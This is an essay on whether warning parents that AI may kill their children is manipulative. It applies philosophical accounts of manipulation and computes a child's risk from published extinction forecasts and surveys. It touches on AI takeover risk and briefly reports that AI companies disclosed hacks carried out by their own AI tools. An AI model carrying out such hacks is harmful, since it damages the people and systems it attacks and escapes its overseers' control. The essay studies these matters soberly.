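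The claim that fear does not track evidence is partly true, since people often react to how terrible an outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is. But fear does respond to some evidence. A mother who finds a lump on her son's neck may be terrified only until a doctor tells her it is a swollen gland. Fear is a poor guide to whether a risk is one in ten or one in a thousand, but so is indifference. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions make important things conspicuous, as fear does with an approaching tornado. Fear of AI could therefore prompt a parent to look at the evidence. This answers the critic only if the parent does look, because evidence has had no chance to correct the fear of someone who goes straight to signing a petition.

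Yudkowsky comes close to conceding that he relies on parental feeling, since he wrote that his demands could succeed only if policymakers realised their own children would die. But that realisation is a belief about the world, and his essay argues for it. One way to tell whether an appeal exploits parental feeling is to ask whether the speaker wants listeners to stay convinced once the fear has worn off. A campaigner who is happy with a signature the parent would withdraw the next morning is relying on fear alone.

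The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because people often influence each other by non-rational means without manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic portrayals of texting while driving, which may contain nothing that drivers didn't already know. Another is the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. If all such influence were manipulation, much of ordinary moral argument would be too. Critics therefore have to explain what makes some emotional appeals manipulative and others acceptable. Philosophers disagree about this, and whether the appeal to parental love counts as manipulative depends on which of their main answers one accepts.

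### Too little room for reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He demonstrated the idea in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) by bringing up his children, who have no bearing on whether his latest book is good. He told the interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years and would be terribly sad if people didn't like it, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope. He then pointed out that he had just committed an act of manipulation.

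Because Sunstein's definition allows for degrees, the same claim about children can be more manipulative in one setting than in another. Readers of the TIME essay come across Nina's lost tooth in the middle of a long argument that they can examine and reject. People who hear Harris's high-school remark in a trailer have almost nothing to reflect on, since they don't learn who the parents he mentions are or why they expect the worst.

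Sunstein also discusses true statements that speakers choose to alarm people. An official might warn that people who skip some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call this manipulation, at least in a mild sense, though it might be justified if it saved enough lives. A campaigner who told parents that the danger to their children had doubled in a year, without saying what it was before, would be doing the same thing.

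Sunstein writes that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. A father might give up his weekends to a campaign because he took a speaker to mean that his daughter would probably die, then learn that the speaker had put the chance at one in ten all along. He could fairly say that the speaker had not let him decide for himself. If he had heard the figure at the start, he might still regret the weekends, but he would not have that complaint.

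The word "sufficiently" is vague, and some protective reactions should not involve reflection at all. A father should pull his daughter out of the road without stopping to deliberate. Sunstein, crediting the philosopher Anne Barnhill, concedes that his definition may not cover attempts to influence judgments that are properly automatic, and Barnhill (2016) discusses such responses in a reply to him. But this limitation doesn't help the appeal much, because a parent has time to think about whether to support a ban on training large AI models.

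### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle starts from the idea that a manipulator leads somebody astray. In his 1996 paper, he compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make things stand out only as much as they matter to the situation. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

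An appeal to fear can therefore be manipulative even when the danger is real. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay people off. When she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her fear is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with which family they should visit. A politician who used fear of extinction to pass a law about phones in schools would be manipulating people in the same way.

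Noggle does not object to strong feeling as such. He thinks it benign to describe the suffering of starving children in Rwanda vividly so that a listener gives it the weight it morally deserves, and he calls this non-rational persuasion. Someone who honestly expects AI to kill today's children, and describes their deaths so that parents take the danger as seriously as it deserves, is doing much the same.

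For Noggle, the ideal setting depends on what the speaker believes. He models this on lying, since a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not a liar. Yudkowsky believed that policymakers' children were going to die, so on this account he was not manipulating anyone when he wrote that they would. A campaigner who wrote the same sentence without believing it would be manipulating readers, even if the children did later die.

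Sincerity may seem too easy a defence to a charge of manipulation. Noggle accepts that, on his view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator, but adds that such a person may be doing something worse. A critic who adopts his account would have to argue that Yudkowsky is badly mistaken about AI. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects Noggle's view but grants that it handles many standard cases. Michael Klenk, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks manipulators may simply be careless about whether their method shows people any reasons. A campaign manager who truly fears extinction, but put a toddler on the poster only because toddlers did best in testing, would be a manipulator on Klenk's account but not on Noggle's.

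The political theorist Keith Dowding, cited in Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), proposes a related test, under which an appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion, and feels it for the same reasons that the listener is supposed to. A politician who dreads immigration because immigrants might vote for the other party, but who tells voters to fear crime, fails the test. So would an AI executive who was worried about competitors and talked to parents about extinction in the hope of getting rules that would shut those competitors out, even if the danger of extinction were real.

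These tests of sincerity work poorly when a message has many authors. Noggle discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. Writers often treat it as a clear case of manipulation, though Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Dowding's judgment would depend on whether the advertisement's makers feared Goldwater themselves, and some may have while others did not. *The AI Doc* raises the same difficulty. Roher was expecting a child and was sincerely worried, but the people who used his fatherhood to sell the film may have felt no such worry, and Noggle offers no rule for deciding whose feelings count.

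### Pressure

Other philosophers think that some manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. In an example quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best option but takes it because the doctor would be upset otherwise. The patient has no false beliefs and knows what is going on, but would find it awkward to refuse. Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* has a family version, in which a father presses his grown-up son to visit by mentioning all the years he spent raising him, which weren't always fun, and the chance that the father won't live much longer.

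An appeal to parental love becomes pressure when refusing would make a parent look unloving, as in "if you loved your children, you would sign this." Frightening a parent about AI is not pressure by itself, because the parent can still refuse without looking unloving. Pressure can also be unintentional. When a mother at a meeting is in tears about her son, asking how she arrived at her probability of extinction seems cruel, and weighing his life against economic growth seems monstrous. Some listeners will agree just to end the conversation.

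Noggle has more recently connected this with his older view by treating pressure as a way of getting people to act against their own judgment. An example would be a father who thinks a petition is foolish but signs it because another parent is holding the clipboard at the school gate.

If the objection is that the appeal pressures people, its published versions look fairly harmless. Yudkowsky's essay does not suggest that people who disagree with him love their children less, and readers can stop reading it. The objection applies better to meetings and parents' group chats, where people have to disagree with someone they will see again. Even there, if AI really has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody's children, parents who do nothing may have reason to feel guilty. But guilt about not signing a particular petition is fair only if the petition would help.

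### A tumour, an insurance policy and a child actor

Whether an appeal to a parent's fear for a child is exploitative depends heavily on other details. For example, a doctor tells a mother that her son has a tumour that will probably kill him without surgery. An insurance seller picks up a father's framed photograph of his daughter and asks what would become of her if he died tonight. Both parents are frightened for their children, and neither the doctor nor the seller has said anything false.

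The doctor is not manipulating the mother under any of the three accounts. She has what she needs to decide, her fear fits the facts, and the doctor is not punishing her for hesitating. The seller's pitch is harder to defend. Sunstein's examples of manipulation include sales pitches that vividly present the consequences of not buying life insurance when a more neutral description would leave the buyer freer to weigh the decision. The father learns nothing from the photograph about how likely he is to die, what the policy costs, or whether a cheaper one would do.

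Small changes can reverse these verdicts. If the doctor knows that the tumour is harmless and calls it deadly, he is lying. If it kills one untreated child in a hundred and he says only that the boy "could die", his statement is true, but it will cause far more fear than the facts support. He might also describe the danger accurately and then recommend an untested therapy at his own clinic. The mother's fear would be a good reason to want some treatment, but it wouldn't be evidence that this one works. Or he might demand a signature before she leaves the room, although the operation could safely wait a fortnight.

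The seller could make his pitch fair without removing the photograph. If he gave the father the death rate for men of his age, showed him a rival's cheaper policy, and left the papers with him for a week, the photograph would only remind the father who the policy was for.

Someone who warns parents about AI has no equivalent of a medical scan to show them. The closest comparison is a doctor whose colleagues disagree about an ambiguous scan, and an honest doctor would mention that disagreement. Fear of extinction also doesn't help a parent judge whether licensing, a treaty or a total ban would work best. A speaker who goes straight from the death of a child to support for a particular bill has left out most of the argument. Sunstein allows that a manipulator may have an excuse when time is short, but a danger that may arrive within ten years still leaves parents time to read opposing arguments.

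The other pair of cases keeps the words the same and changes the speaker. A mother tells a public meeting, "I lie awake thinking there won't be a tenth birthday." An advertising agency then hires an eight-year-old actor to say the same sentence to a camera. The mother's audience learns that she is afraid. The child is reciting a script, so viewers learn nothing about the child's own feelings, and those who believe the child really lies awake are misled.

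It would help if viewers knew that the child was acting. Sunstein points out that everyone understands what advertisements are for, and thinks the ethical limits depend partly on such expectations. Who was paying would also matter. Under Dowding's test, a group of parents who really have the fear and can explain it would have a good case for hiring an actor to express it, but an agency that would just as readily make the opposite film for a chip company would not.

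Real testimony can become more like the actor's version when organisers select it for emotional effect. If they interview 200 parents and present the one who cries most, every word may be sincere, but the audience gets a distorted idea of how parents in general feel.

### Manipulation in a good cause

An advocate might accept that the appeal is manipulative but say that this is justified when everybody's life is at stake. Sunstein agrees that a manipulative act can be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, in which an interrogator has to find a bomb that a terrorist has hidden in a city. Few people would blame the interrogator for playing on the terrorist's emotions.

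But in that story nobody doubts that there is a bomb. The parent is still trying to decide whether AI is likely to kill everyone, so advocates who manipulate parents based on their own forecast are treating the disputed question as settled. Sunstein's general suspicion of manipulators also applies here, since they often have their own agendas or know less than they think. If they really cared about their listeners' interests, they could usually try to persuade them instead.

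### Published accusations of fear-mongering

Most writers who attacked AI warnings in September and October 2026 criticized extinction talk in general and said little about children. Some would object to frightening people even if the danger were large. Others mainly think the danger is small, or that talk of it distracts from something worse, and would presumably not object to the appeal if they came to believe the forecast.

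Sceptics about the danger include the science writer Philip Ball. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes extinction as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complains that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

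Some critics also complain that the warnings are advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones was writing for Pull the Plug, one of the groups behind the London march, so the accusation also comes from people who campaign against AI companies. He says criti-hype "dilutes our judgment" because journalists repeat round percentages without asking for evidence, and the public no longer knows what to believe. This objection would hold even if the percentages were about right.

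The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation "an op" and said he and the television presenter Anderson Cooper wanted to "stoke as much fear as possible". It suspected Anthropic of seeking regulation that would eliminate competitors, and pointed out that advocacy groups funded by the same investor in Anthropic had reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with anyone. The timing is weak evidence of a plot, because groups that had been making the same argument for years would have wanted to share his post anyway. The Daily Wire also said people should take the concerns seriously, whatever the motives behind them.

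David Strom, a columnist at the conservative site HotAir, shares the suspicion about a cartel but also objects to the fear itself. *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026) argues that a cinematic danger makes people feel they must act at once, so they stop judging the proposed remedies with proper caution. Strom compares the warnings to the handling of COVID and says terrified people will do things "they would normally recoil from." This is close to Sunstein's account, and it is a good point about how fear affects policy. It holds even if Strom is wrong about motives, since sincere people can also rush others into bad laws.

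In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Fortune's AI reporter Forlini (2026) makes the milder complaint that a warning without specifics is more likely to make the public anxious than to change anything. Coxon's main request was to fellow researchers, which left everyone else afraid and with nothing obvious to do. Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, expected the fear to produce "terrible policy". But Forlini thinks the warning still has value, partly because it might encourage other insiders to speak, and notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares.

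The criticism closest to the appeal itself comes from a review of *The AI Doc* on the website Sarah G. Vincent Views (2026), which accuses the film of giving up critical thought in exchange for access to powerful people while "shielding itself behind universal sentiment" about reproduction. The reviewer also complains that the interviewees make repeated assertions without proof. The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* is kinder to the same emotional approach and praises Roher for trying to start a conversation more than to reach conclusions.

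The harsher review also describes parental feeling working in the opposite direction, to reassure. It says that Roher finds Altman very comforting, partly because Altman is expecting a first child too, and that the film gives this shared experience more weight than what Altman has done. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* similarly objects that when Roher asks his interviewees whether they would recommend having a child now, the heads of AI companies, who have a great deal of money riding on public confidence, tell him to go ahead.

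## Whether the claim is accurate

Hardly anyone on either side would defend frightening parents with a falsehood, so both need to know whether the claim is true, which depends on its wording. "Your child may not grow up", "your child will probably not grow up" and "your child will not grow up" are different forecasts, and a person could accept the first while thinking the other two absurd.

"May not" is true if the chance is anything above zero, so the claim is almost impossible to refute. Any parent could also say it about cancer or car crashes, but parents rarely do, because the chance of a child dying that way is tiny. Saying it about AI implies that the danger is big enough to deserve attention, which is misleading if AI threatens a child less than the dangers parents already live with.

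The claim that a child "will probably not" grow up is accurate only if the chance of extinction is above 50 percent. Both that claim and "will not" also require extinction to come before the child reaches adulthood. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone in 2060 should still expect a child who is five today to grow up and die at 38.

### A five-year-old in December 2026

Hubinger's estimate is the easiest of the well-known ones to apply to a child, because it has a specific outcome and a deadline. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent.

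Take a child who turns five in December 2026 and will turn eighteen in December 2039. That is thirteen years away, three years past the end of Hubinger's forecast, so the sum needs an assumption about the extra years. The simplest is that the risk is the same every year. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years leaves a 90 percent chance of getting through them, and thirteen years is 1.3 times as long:

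chance that AI kills the child before eighteen = 1 − 0.9^1.3 ≈ 12.8 percent

The yearly risk is about 1.05 percent. The risk over thirteen years is a little less than thirteen times the yearly risk, because AI can kill the child in a given year only if it hasn't already done so. On the same assumption, a baby born in December 2026 faces a risk of about 17 percent, and a sixteen-year-old about 2 percent.

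The risk probably isn't the same every year, though. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger called the danger from existing models "low" and said he was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. If he is right, most of the danger comes towards the end of the ten years. This hardly matters for the five-year-old, who will still be a child then and so faces at least the full 10 percent. The sixteen-year-old will be an adult by the end of 2028, so the 2 percent is probably too high.

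For comparison, the official *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that if American death rates stayed at their 2024 levels, 99,344 of every 100,000 newborns would reach the age of five and 99,071 would reach eighteen. The difference is 273 deaths, so a five-year-old's chance of dying before adulthood is about 0.27 percent, or 1 in 364. If Hubinger is right, AI is about 47 times as dangerous to that child as disease, accidents and violence combined.

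The two risks also differ in how the deaths would be spread. In a group of 364 five-year-olds, ordinary causes will kill about one before they are all eighteen. On Hubinger's estimate, AI has about a one in eight chance of killing all 364 and will otherwise kill none of them.

The life table also provides a rough threshold for "may not." If the risk of extinction within ten years were 0.21 percent, about 1 in 470, the child's risk of dying from it by the eighteenth birthday would equal the ordinary risk of death. Anyone with a higher estimate thinks AI is a bigger threat to the child than everything in the life table combined. "Will probably not" would require a risk of about 41 percent within ten years, four times the minimum Hubinger gave. If his estimate is taken as 10 percent, a five-year-old may not grow up but probably will.

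### Estimates without a date

Many published estimates have no deadline, so a parent can't apply them to a child without guessing when the danger would come. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI ever causes extinction at 25 percent. If half of that risk falls after December 2039, the five-year-old's risk up to that date is 12.5 percent, almost the same as under Hubinger's much lower figure. If four-fifths falls later, it is 5 percent.

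Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give some idea of the right fraction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outdoes strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing much more. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2050.

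Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives a chance of about one in five that AGI exists by the year the child turns eighteen. If these dates are right, a parent should count roughly a quarter of a risk estimate that gives no date, or somewhat more if an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one. But the panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

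Some estimates also cover outcomes that children could survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. That might include a lasting dictatorship. If everyone dies in half of the catastrophes covered by Amodei's 25 percent, and half of those extinctions happen before 2040, the five-year-old's chance of being killed by then is about 6 percent. Both fractions are invented, but a campaigner who presents 25 percent as a child's chance of dying is also assuming that every such catastrophe would kill everyone and happen before 2040.

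### Who says what

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about the individual estimates it collects. The figures below therefore do not all estimate the probability of the same outcome.

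| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years in one account | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | none given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
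| Elon Musk, xAI | about 20% | "doom" | none given | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | under 0.01% | "doom" | none given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom" | none given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or 99.99% | "doom" | none given | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Axios |

The thirty-year deadline for Hinton's estimate comes from JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026), which describes the outcome as catastrophe, not extinction. If Hinton meant that everyone might die within thirty years, and the risk is spread evenly over that time, the five-year-old's chance of being killed before eighteen is between 4 and 9 percent. If LeCun's figure is right, the chance is under 0.01 percent, less than a twenty-seventh of the ordinary risk, and telling parents that AI may kill their children would be scaremongering.

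Hinton has since said that anyone who produces such numbers is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he adds that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios reports that "10 percent" can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The 12.8 percent figure is calculated by assuming that Hubinger's guess is right, so nobody should present it to a parent as a measurement.

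Hinton's remark doesn't favour the sceptics, because a guess can be too low as well as too high. A person has to be about 99.8 percent confident that AI won't kill everyone within ten years to be sure that it threatens a five-year-old less than ordinary causes do. That is a lot of confidence to have about a technology changing this fast.

A commenter on the online essay *AI might kill everyone* puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. Typical mammal species last around a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade. The commenter goes lower because humans live all over the globe and are harder to wipe out than most mammals. This is a sensible way to begin when nothing unusual is happening. But the commenter also says that mammals usually die out because of a changing climate or competition from other species, and pessimists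 fear that superintelligence would be a far stronger competitor than any mammal has faced. The average for mammals is therefore weak evidence about whether the pessimists are right.

There is more agreement about the systems that already exist. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger's "low" is consistent with this. So a speaker who tells parents that today's chatbots might kill their children contradicts even the alarmed insiders. However, the finding covers only the systems the report assessed. Later that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed hacks that their own AI tools had carried out, according to a BBC report reprinted in Nairobi Law Monthly.

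The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, calls the insiders' rhetoric "quite frankly, deranged" and tries to counter it by describing how the technology would work. He says Hubinger has in mind an old-fashioned computer program that keeps sending a language model a description of its goal and current state. This helps readers who imagine something like a film robot, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. The danger of such a program depends on how capable the model is, and Hubinger is worried about models that don't exist yet.

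### Surveys of researchers

Surveys don't depend on which individuals journalists happen to quote. The best-known one questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One version of its question concerned the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

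That question had no deadline. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, there were four versions of the question, one of them limited to the next 100 years. Three had a median of 5 percent and the fourth 10 percent. Adding a deadline made oddly little difference, which suggests that many respondents were expressing a general level of worry without calculating anything.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think the risk is a real concern. Both are right. The survey shows that ordinary researchers don't dismiss the danger, but its 5 percent figure can't be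 used to estimate one child's chances, because it combines death with disempowerment over an unlimited period.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, for specific years, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in May and June 2026. It defines an AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

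The five-year-old turns eighteen about halfway between 2030 and 2050, when the chance of such a catastrophe would be around 3 percent with fast progress and 0.5 percent with slow. The catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of people to everyone, so the child's own risk would be between 0.3 and 3 percent in the fast case and between 0.05 and 0.5 percent in the slow one. The ordinary risk of 0.27 percent is just below the fast range and near the middle of the slow one. These experts' forecasts therefore support "may not grow up" if progress is fast and leave it doubtful if progress is slow, but they don't support "probably" in either case.

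In another survey, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk, the team reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This shows that few researchers think of AI mainly as a threat to everyone's life. It doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent, since a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

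Each side has a reason to discount the other's experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Perhaps they would worry more if they had read the arguments. But surveys of safety specialists are bound to produce high estimates, since the field attracts worried people. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent before anyone spoke, three times the researchers' mean. Differences in the question and the date account for some of the gap, but the audience was also self-selected.

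### "The insider conversation"

Two of the best-known versions of the appeal are partly claims about what insiders believe. Yudkowsky's TIME essay presents the grief over Nina's tooth as the subject of "the insider conversation". In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter who worked full-time on AI risk objected that this came from the partner of one insider, whose views were at the extreme end, and that ordinary readers could easily mistake it for the insider conversation. The commenter also thought that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying, without any sign of doubt, that everyone will die.

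Another participant replied that the passage probably left the public better informed, because most people had no idea how seriously the builders of AI took the possibility. This participant had felt the same about their own daughter for about two years. The household in the essay was therefore not unique, but two households are too few to show how common the feeling is in the profession. The participant guessed that most people building such systems put the danger at perhaps 5 percent or more, and agreed that the essay would have been better if it had acknowledged some uncertainty.

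The statements of September 2026 weaken the first half of the objection. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI, said publicly that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the leading companies had sounded more and more frightened in conversations with its reporters over several months. An essay that described insiders as worried about extinction would now be easy to defend.

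But the belief that a daughter is "not going to get a chance to grow up" is much more pessimistic than Hubinger's. At 10 percent within ten years, a five-year-old has about an 87 percent chance of reaching eighteen without AI killing her. Statements by Anthropic employees in 2026 about much stronger systems also can't show what most insiders were saying to one another in March 2023.

The September statements are not independent measurements. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all do safety research at the same company, and Marks was giving an impression of senior colleagues' views, not poll results. PinkNews reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Coxon denied this and said that executives tone down their fears in the press and admit them in private. If that is true, published estimates are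 too low, but outsiders cannot check this.

The number of people who saw Coxon's post doesn't help establish whether the claim is accurate either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. He cites research on "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. Better evidence of wide concern is that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. But someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, or who worried only about hacking, could sensibly have signed the request.

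### Parents who don't expect high school

Harris's remark in *The AI Doc* is easier to defend than the essay's claim, because it requires only two acquaintances who don't expect their child to reach high school. A five-year-old is about nine years from high school, and a 50 percent chance of death by then corresponds to about 54 percent within ten years, more than five times Hubinger's minimum.

Some people, including Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, do give estimates that high, although their published figures don't include the early date. They are a minority even among specialists. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field answered a survey about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, and nine of them said 70 percent or more. Even those nine estimates cover a period that ends decades after today's children grow up, and some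 may refer to losing control without anyone dying.

The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* first reports Harris's remark as a belief held by friends of his, but four sentences later it attributes the fear for their children's existence within the next decade to "the people who know way more about what could go wrong". Harris didn't say that, but he chose to mention the most frightened people he knew and didn't indicate how common their view was. Adding a sentence such as "most of the people I know in the field think it's less likely than that" would have made the remark much harder to misunderstand.

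### Hedges that survive a retelling

How a speaker should qualify the appeal depends on what they believe and which version they use. When a mother tells a meeting "I'm afraid my son won't grow up", listeners may hear a prediction. If she thinks he probably will grow up, she should say so. An appeal about the listener's own children should give a probability and name the person who holds it, as in "The head of alignment science at Anthropic thinks there's more than a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and that includes your children." Listeners can check this and find out who disagrees.

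Only the forecast in the innocent-children appeal needs hedging. Saying "AI could kill every child alive, and none of them agreed to the risk" is as strong a moral complaint as saying they will certainly all die. People object to a drunk driver taking a child home even if the car will probably arrive safely.

Yudkowsky's case is harder because he believes that everyone will die if the work goes ahead, so writing "may" would misrepresent his view. He could add that most researchers think the danger is much smaller, which would tell readers how unusual his forecast is without weakening it.

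Someone in the online discussion of his essay defended leaving out such qualifications, arguing that if you think there might be a lion in the bush, you shout to your tribe to get back and save the long conversation for later. Another participant answered that avoiding extinction takes careful understanding, unlike avoiding a lion. A third pointed out that the bush may contain things the tribe needs. The lion is also a poor comparison because a false alarm about one wastes only a minute, while a worldwide ban on training large models could last for decades, and people would be living under it long before the longer conversation took place.

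The slogan "AI could kill our children" is short enough for a placard and true on nearly every estimate in the table, but it is vague, because "could" covers both Yampolskiy's near-certainty and a chance of one in ten million. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was similarly vague when he warned of a "non-zero chance", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. His phrase doesn't exaggerate the risk, but a parent who hears it learns almost nothing about how worried to be.

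Some hedges are more likely than others to be kept when a claim is repeated. Harris limited the claim by opening with "I know people who", which JoBlo changed to "most people". Hubinger's hedge was a number, 10 percent, and PinkNews kept it in a sixteen-word headline that also included the ten-year deadline and the fact that an Anthropic researcher was speaking. The headline left out his comment that existing models pose a low risk, but the article included it. Sixteen words are too many for a placard meant to be read from across a street, but they would fit on a banner or at the top of a leaflet.

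## How thinking about one's own child changes judgments of risk

A parent can hear an accurate forecast, with all its hedges, and still misjudge it. Suppose a father reads that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and then thinks of his daughter. He might come to believe the chance is closer to 30 percent. He might still believe 10 percent but care more about the risk and be willing to give up more to reduce it. Or he might put more or less effort into finding out whether Hubinger is right.

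It would be a mistake for a father to raise his estimate of the risk from AI because he loves his daughter, since his love isn't evidence about AI. Caring more about the risk would be a preference, and a reasonable one for a parent. Thinking about her could help or hurt his efforts to learn about the risk. He might spend the evening reading sceptics, or he might be too upset to read anything except more warnings.

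It is hard to tell from the outside whether a parent has raised their estimate of a danger's probability or gives more weight to the outcome. Roughly, how much a danger should move someone depends on the probability multiplied by the weight, so a father who has wrongly tripled his estimate may sign the same petition as one who cares three times as much. To tell them apart, someone has to ask each father for his estimate and what he would sacrifice to lower the risk, and look at what he has read. Critics who say that parental feeling distorts judgment need evidence that it changes the estimate or discourages checking, not just that parents care intensely about their children.

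### A reminder of parenthood

In the best-known experiments on this, *The vigilant parent* (Eibach and Mock, 2011) found that parents saw more risk and made more cautious choices when reminded that they were parents. In a second study, parents reminded of this also trusted strangers less. According to *Stranger danger* (Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues, 2013), the reminder was only a question about whether people had children, which some parents answered before the questions about danger and others answered after. Parents who had not yet answered it saw no more danger than people without children did. The effect therefore seems to come from thinking about being a parent rather than from a lasting trait of parents.

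The question about children contained no information about any danger. If it changed parents' average judgment, the average was wrong either before the reminder or after it. The reminded parents may have been overanxious, or the others complacent. The experiment can't show which, because that would require comparing parents' answers with injury or crime figures.

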